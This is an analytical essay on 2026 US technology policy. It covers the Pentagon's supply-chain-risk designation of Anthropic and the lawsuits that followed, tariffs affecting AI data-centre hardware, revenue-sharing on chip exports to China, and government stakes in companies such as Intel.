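The 2026 dispute was over what the military could do with Claude, Anthropic's model. The government relied on laws meant to protect its supply chains from sabotage, not on the order on "woke" AI.

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, directed his department to add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company refused on 26 February, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a news site that follows AI litigation.

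On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no business working with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic" (Xinhua, *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful*, 2026). The formal determination followed on 3 March.

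These measures differ in scope. Ending a contract because the supplier won't accept its terms is ordinary purchasing. Telling contractors not to use Claude in the department's systems is harder to classify, since a customer may reasonably specify what goes into the products it buys. Hegseth's statement went further. Taken literally, it would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its own accounting.

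Anthropic sued on 9 March. In the Cato Institute's *Cato Expert Warns of First Amendment Stakes in Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston called the case "far more than just a standard procurement dispute". She argued that even if the department had real security concerns, the designation and the attempts to blacklist the company elsewhere in government went far beyond the least restrictive response. In a later post excerpted by Cato, she wrote that the retaliation should concern people whether or not they shared Anthropic's worries about misuse.

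### The brief Cato joined

Cato also joined a *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) that the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, filed the same day with the Electronic Frontier Foundation and two other organisations. The brief makes two main arguments.

One argument is that Anthropic's design choices are speech. People at the company decide what Claude will and won't do, much as editors decide what a newspaper prints, and the Supreme Court has protected similar choices by online platforms. Forcing Anthropic to remove Claude's safeguards would therefore compel it to express things it does not want to. The other argument is that the government punished Anthropic for its views. To support this, the groups noted that Hegseth had complained of "ideological whims" and promised a "more patriotic" service, and that Trump had called the company "RADICAL" and "WOKE".

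The retaliation argument is the stronger of the two. The brief's example of a user asking Claude whether it is patriotic to oppose a war is easy to see as speech, but selecting targets and launching missiles is much less like publishing an opinion. Özden (2026) explained in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* that Anthropic's complaint relied mainly on retaliation for its public statements about AI safety and did not make the separate argument about compelled speech. In a second brief, filed on 17 June, FIRE (2026) and its allies, again including Cato, put more weight on those public statements.

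The groups treated the loss of the contract separately from the designation. They conceded in a footnote that the Pentagon "arguably has more leeway" over whom it does business with. They still considered the termination "highly suspect", because an otherwise lawful decision can become unlawful if the government makes it to punish speech.

In a filing quoted by RTÉ, the government replied that Anthropic's refusal to lift its restrictions "is conduct, not protected speech". It described the dispute as a failed contract negotiation and said nobody had tried to restrict the company's expression. MeriTalk reported that officials wanted to use AI to shoot down enemy drones without "having to call Anthropic for permission". The Pentagon also denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*.

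Its security argument was more specific. Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, wrote that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails and weights, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. This made him question whether the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and denied having a remote "kill switch".

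### Two courts, two answers

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the case proceeded in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March. In a ruling quoted by EFF, she wrote that punishing Anthropic for drawing public attention to the government's position was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused on 8 April to pause the designation it was reviewing, according to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Watchdog Group Files Amicus Brief Blasting Illegal Federal Actions Against Anthropic* (2026). Cato had supported Anthropic's request there too, according to the company's brief (Anthropic, 2026).

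Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August and permanently barred the government from enforcing the challenged measures, as CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports. She found that the government's behaviour was inconsistent with its stated fears. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act on Anthropic, which would have implied that the company was essential to national security. Just after the designation, the department was still pursuing a contract with the company.

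The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, two to one, in a case under a 2018 law that defines supply-chain risk more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, whatever their motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and the department could not simply keep using an old one. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law in her case.

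But the two courts differed on speech. The D.C. majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected, but found that the department had acted because the company refused an essential contract term. The majority left it to the president and the secretary of war to balance the risks, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

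The refusal explains why the department wanted a different supplier better than it explains why officials needed to label the company a security risk, when they could have ended the contract and told contractors what software to use. The majority answered that examining every contractor's use of Claude would have brought delay, expense and uncertainty, so Hegseth could make a "clean break". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was meant for subversion and deception, not for a supplier that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

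On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court rehears the case or the Supreme Court intervenes, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

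## Tariffs, chip exports and government stakes in companies

The Trump administration has also used trade policy and share purchases to steer technology companies. In his March 2025 comments to the White House, Mittelsteadt warned that tariffs would raise the cost of AI just as American firms were promising to invest more than a trillion dollars over four years.

### The warning about tariffs

Governments often use tariffs, which are taxes on imports, to encourage companies to manufacture at home. Mittelsteadt argued that this could not work for some of the materials in AI hardware. American ore is too poor to supply tantalum, a metal in Nvidia's AI chips, and the United States has produced none since 1959. His other example, gallium arsenide, is less convincing because he blamed clean-air rules for the end of American production in 1985, and an administration that likes deregulation could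 try to change those rules.

He also expected tariffs to raise the price of things American factories can make. Chip prices rose 3–4 percent after the 2018–19 tariffs on Chinese goods, which cost the technology sector $32 billion in tax. A rise of that size would not have stopped the AI boom. Chips account for about 54 percent of data centre spending, according to CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, so the rise would have added roughly 2 percent to the total. But by then Trump was threatening a 25 percent tariff on foreign chips.

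The building that houses the servers accounts for another 23 percent of construction costs, and steel is its main component. Mittelsteadt therefore thought steel tariffs could slow construction, although steel alone must account for much less than 23 percent of the costs.

Power transformers, which convert electricity to the voltage a data centre needs, were a more serious problem. Buyers were already waiting 120–210 weeks (about two to four years) for them, and American factories met only 20 percent of demand. Most of the rest came from Canada, Mexico and China, and Mittelsteadt feared that these countries might retaliate against new tariffs by restricting supplies. A data centre can't open without transformers, so a shortage could do much more harm than higher prices.

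### What the administration taxed

In practice, Trump spared most of the expensive hardware. In 2025 he exempted computers and their parts from his global tariffs. The exemption covers $34 billion of imports a month, according to Apricitas' *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom*. In January 2026 he imposed a 25 percent tariff on a few advanced chips under Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports for national security reasons. But the tariff does not apply to chips for American data centres, start-ups and several other uses, according to Reuters' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on imports of some advanced computing chips* (2026). Hsiao calculated in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (2026) that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country almost untaxed in the first half of 2026.

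Trump was harder on metals, and since April 2026 importers have paid the metals tariffs on a product's full value, not only on the metal in it, according to White & Case's *United States modifies steel, aluminum, and copper Section 232 tariffs*.

| Import | Treatment after April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips for large American data centres | Exempt from the 25% chip tariff |
| Processor boards and server racks | Exempt from the metals tariffs |
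| Steel, aluminium and copper | 50% |
| Many products containing those metals | 25% |
| Some electrical grid equipment | 15% until 2028, then 25% |

The administration therefore came close to following Mittelsteadt's advice on computing hardware, but not on building materials. His worry about transformers is harder to assess. Waits for power transformers averaged 128 weeks in mid-2025, according to POWER's *Transformers in 2026*, and pv magazine (2026) reported in May that waits for large ones were as long as four years. Both figures fall within the range he gave in March 2025, so they don't show that tariffs made the delays worse. The tariffs probably did raise prices, including for American transformer makers, who buy foreign electrical steel and copper wire.

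Manufacturers have committed nearly $2 billion to new transformer capacity since 2023, but Hitachi Energy's big plant in Virginia won't be ready until 2028. Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, disputes that there is a shortage. He told POWER that he could deliver a standard unit 12 to 14 months after a customer approved the drawings, and that utilities' purchasing rules lead them to overlook suppliers like him.

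In April 2026 Cato used the exemptions to argue against the rest of the tariffs. In *The AI Boom Is Being Fueled by Imports—and Free Trade*, Lincicome, Carrillo Obregon and Smitson (2026) pointed out that the industry driving American growth was importing its equipment almost tariff-free. They accepted that free trade was not the only cause of the boom, but wondered how many other industries would benefit from the same treatment.

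The exemptions may not last. A review that could end the exemption for data centres was due on 1 July 2026, but the government had not published it by late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that companies producing in the United States would not pay the coming chip tariffs (The Korea Times, 2026, *Lutnick*).

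The cost of ending the exemption depends heavily on that promise. CSIS estimated that a 100 percent tariff on all chips and products containing them would add $1.4 trillion to a $2.7 trillion build-out, but that exempting companies that invest in American factories would remove most of that cost. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) estimates that even a 25 percent tariff on chips and servers would act as a 15.6 percent tax on data-centre construction. CCIA, a technology trade group that also funded the CSIS study, wants the government to extend the present exemption to data centres below 100 megawatts.

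On 25 November USTR (2026), the president's trade office, declared the industrial practices of 14 economies unreasonable and proposed action against them. In *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免*, a Taiwanese news report, 羅 (2026) explained that the draft tariffs on Taiwan, of 15 or possibly 25 percent, would exempt servers and chips but apply to power supplies, batteries and cooling fans imported separately. A company that assembles its servers in Taiwan would pay less than one that imports the parts and assembles them in America, even though the policy is meant to bring manufacturing home.

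### Federal backing for AI exports

The White House proposed the full-stack export programme in the Action Plan. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, companies take part by forming a consortium that can supply a whole package and applying to the Commerce Department. The department took its first proposals between 1 April and 30 June 2026 and decides within 60 days. Selected consortia can get federal financing, priority for export licences, and help from American diplomats, who may, for instance, press a foreign government to relax its rules.

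The money for the AI export programme comes from existing agencies. The Export-Import Bank, which had about $100 billion of unused lending capacity in September 2025, promises "potentially billions" for AI exports. The International Development Finance Corporation can invest up to $205 billion over six years, but it has never committed more than $12 billion in a year. Both agencies also have to finance energy and critical minerals. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, wants up to a quarter of both agencies' limits, or about $75 billion, set aside for the programme.

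Supporters cite competition from China. According to a commentary from the foreign-policy think tank CFR, federal incentives should help American companies compete with heavily subsidised Chinese products. The America First Policy Institute adds that the first products to spread are hard to displace because developers build on the tools they know. It cites Transsion, Africa's largest smartphone company, which made Chinese AI models the default on its phones in 2025. As a result, over 40 percent of the continent's smartphone users now get a Chinese model unless they choose another.

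The programme could still waste money. Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* accepts the strategy but warns that the government may mostly claim credit for deals that companies would have closed anyway. The America First Policy Institute cites research finding that each dollar from the Export-Import Bank adds $4.50 to exports. But that estimate is for the bank's lending in general, and the biggest AI companies can raise private capital far more easily than most exporters.

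In the Cato Institute's July 2025 statement, Mittelsteadt praised AI diplomacy but did not mention the financing. His praise was not an endorsement of these subsidies, because diplomats can open markets by negotiating the removal of trade barriers, without lending money. Lincicome also did not discuss the export programme in his two 2026 articles on government stakes in companies.

### A share of chip sales to China

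The administration soon departed from its own plan on export controls. The International Center for Law & Economics' *tldr White House AI Action Plan* (2025) notes that the White House suggested using tariffs to press allies into adopting restrictions like America's. In April 2025, the administration had barred Nvidia and AMD from selling China two AI chips, the H20 and the MI308. In August, less than three weeks after publishing the plan, it agreed to let the sales resume in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

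In a blog post written within days of the news, scholars at the Cato Institute questioned whether this was legal, because the Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. They admitted that this argument has a weakness, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC probably makes both chips in Taiwan. If TSMC ships them directly from there to China, they are still subject to American export controls, which cover foreign goods made with American technology, but they have not been exported from any state.

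The other legal argument does not depend on where TSMC makes the chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the controls, prohibits the government from charging a fee for considering a licence application.

They also called the deal "crony capitalism". A president who can block a company's trade can make it bargain for permission, and large companies have more to offer. Trump had threatened a 25 percent tariff on iPhones made abroad, and Apple later said it would invest $600 billion in the United States. Just before the Nvidia deal, the White House had announced a 100 percent tariff on chips, with exemptions for companies building in the country. As with regulation, Cato's scholars feared that big companies would win exceptions while everyone else paid. The 100 percent tariff had still not taken effect the following January, when Trump imposed the much narrower chip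 tariff, but Apple had already promised its investment.

Their last objection was that the government had put national security up for sale. In April officials had feared that the H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. By August Trump was calling the chip obsolete, and nobody had explained why the earlier concern no longer applied. They cited a Financial Times estimate that the government might earn $7.5 billion, or more likely half that, but a payment of any size would not make the chip less useful in a supercomputer.

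People who want to withhold the chips from China would object to the sales even if the government took no money. Their argument is essentially the one the administration made in April, that the chips would strengthen Chinese computing. There is also a commercial argument. Just Security observes that a shortage of chips prevents China from offering complete AI packages abroad, so selling it chips could undermine the American export programme.

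Lutnick answered that China should keep relying on American technology. The Cato authors did not call for restoring the ban. They argued that the controls had pushed China to develop substitutes, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, and that the case for restrictions now looked weaker. That argument is in tension with their complaint about selling security. If the controls no longer protected much, the government gave up little by lifting them, and its main fault was charging for permission it should have given for free.

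In December 2025 the administration approved sales of more advanced chips in return for a 25 percent share of the revenue. The January tariff then gave it a different legal basis for collecting the money. Because chips for most American uses are exempt, the tax falls mainly on chips that pass through the United States on their way to another country. Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* describes this as a constitutional workaround. It may work, since the government now collects an import duty instead of a licence fee. But the security rationale is strange, because the Commerce Department had found that imported chips threatened national security, and the tariff mainly taxes the ones that will leave the country.

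### Intel and state corporatism

The Action Plan also relied on the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that provided $53 billion in subsidies, largely for the chip industry. Reason criticised the plan for invoking the law to fund manufacturing technologies. The plan did not propose that the government become a shareholder in chipmakers, but the government took a stake in Intel in August 2025. Mittelsteadt's July statement came before that deal but after the government had bought into MP Materials, a mining company.

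Lincicome (2026), in *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism*, argued that such stakes were worse than ordinary industrial policy. A subsidy or tariff usually applies to a whole industry, rests on a law, and leaves companies to run themselves. Under what he called state corporatism, the government takes a continuing interest, usually a financial one, in the success of a single company. He also considered these deals more coercive because officials often threatened the company first. The government had owned shares before, notably in General Motors after the 2008 financial crisis, but it acquired those in an emergency and planned from the start to sell them.

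Trump publicly urged Intel's board to dismiss its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over alleged Chinese ties that Lincicome calls baseless, and threatened to withhold CHIPS Act money. Trump dropped the attacks after meeting Tan, and Intel gave the government 9.9 percent of its shares in exchange for $8.9 billion in CHIPS Act grants.

The government paid $20.47 a share for Intel stock when the market price was $24.80. Its $8.9 billion therefore bought about 435 million shares, worth about $10.8 billion. Existing shareholders bore the discount of about $1.9 billion. If Intel would otherwise have received the grants without giving up shares, those shareholders lost the whole $10.8 billion.

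The same calculation is also the best argument for the deal, because taxpayers received $10.8 billion in shares for money that the government might otherwise have given away. Trump told the Wall Street Journal that the government should take stakes in companies "when people need something" and that doing so is "very American". In June 2026 he celebrated after Intel's shares had risen more than sixfold in ten months. At six times the August price, the government's stake would have been worth about $65 billion.

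In *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, his reply that August, Lincicome (2026) argued that political favour explained much of the rise. Trump and Lutnick had reportedly pressed Apple to use Intel's factories while Apple was seeking a tariff exemption, which it received. Trump later announced a deal between the two companies. Neither had confirmed the deal, but Intel's market value rose by tens of billions of dollars in a day. A Cato analysis found that Intel would have been worth $268 billion less if its shares had only kept pace with the semiconductor industry. Lincicome conceded that some of this gap was due to Tan's turnaround plan, but the analysis doesn't show how much because it measures only the size of the gap.

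He called the taxpayers' gain an illusion for two reasons. First, the government has to sell its shares to realise the gain, and he thought a sale unlikely because private investors would leave too. Second, almost all the gain came from Intel, while several other stakes were worth less than the government had paid. Intel's shares fell almost 40 percent between June and August. But a 40 percent fall from $65 billion would still leave about $39 billion, more than four times the original outlay. Unsold shares are also still an asset, and the government did eventually sell its General Motors shares, though at a loss of $10.5 billion.

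Lincicome's argument that government stakes can harm the wider economy applies whether Intel's share price rises or falls. Investors who buy a company's shares for its political backing have less money for its competitors, and lenders may charge those competitors more. The government may also prevent sensible business decisions. For example, it can buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share if the company scales back its factories. Officials would presumably reply that the subsidy was meant to keep chip factories in America. The government also holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto many decisions, and it stopped the company from halting production at an old plant in Illinois.

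Lincicome counted government stakes in 12 companies in February 2026, and by August Cato's tally had reached 31 deals. More than a dozen of these relied on the CHIPS Act, which does not expressly authorise the government to own shares. A defence bill before Congress would give the Pentagon explicit authority to buy stakes, with some limits. Lincicome instead wanted Congress to set terms for selling them. By his reasoning, selling could be expensive, because investors who bought Intel shares for the company's political backing would have good reason to sell before the government did.
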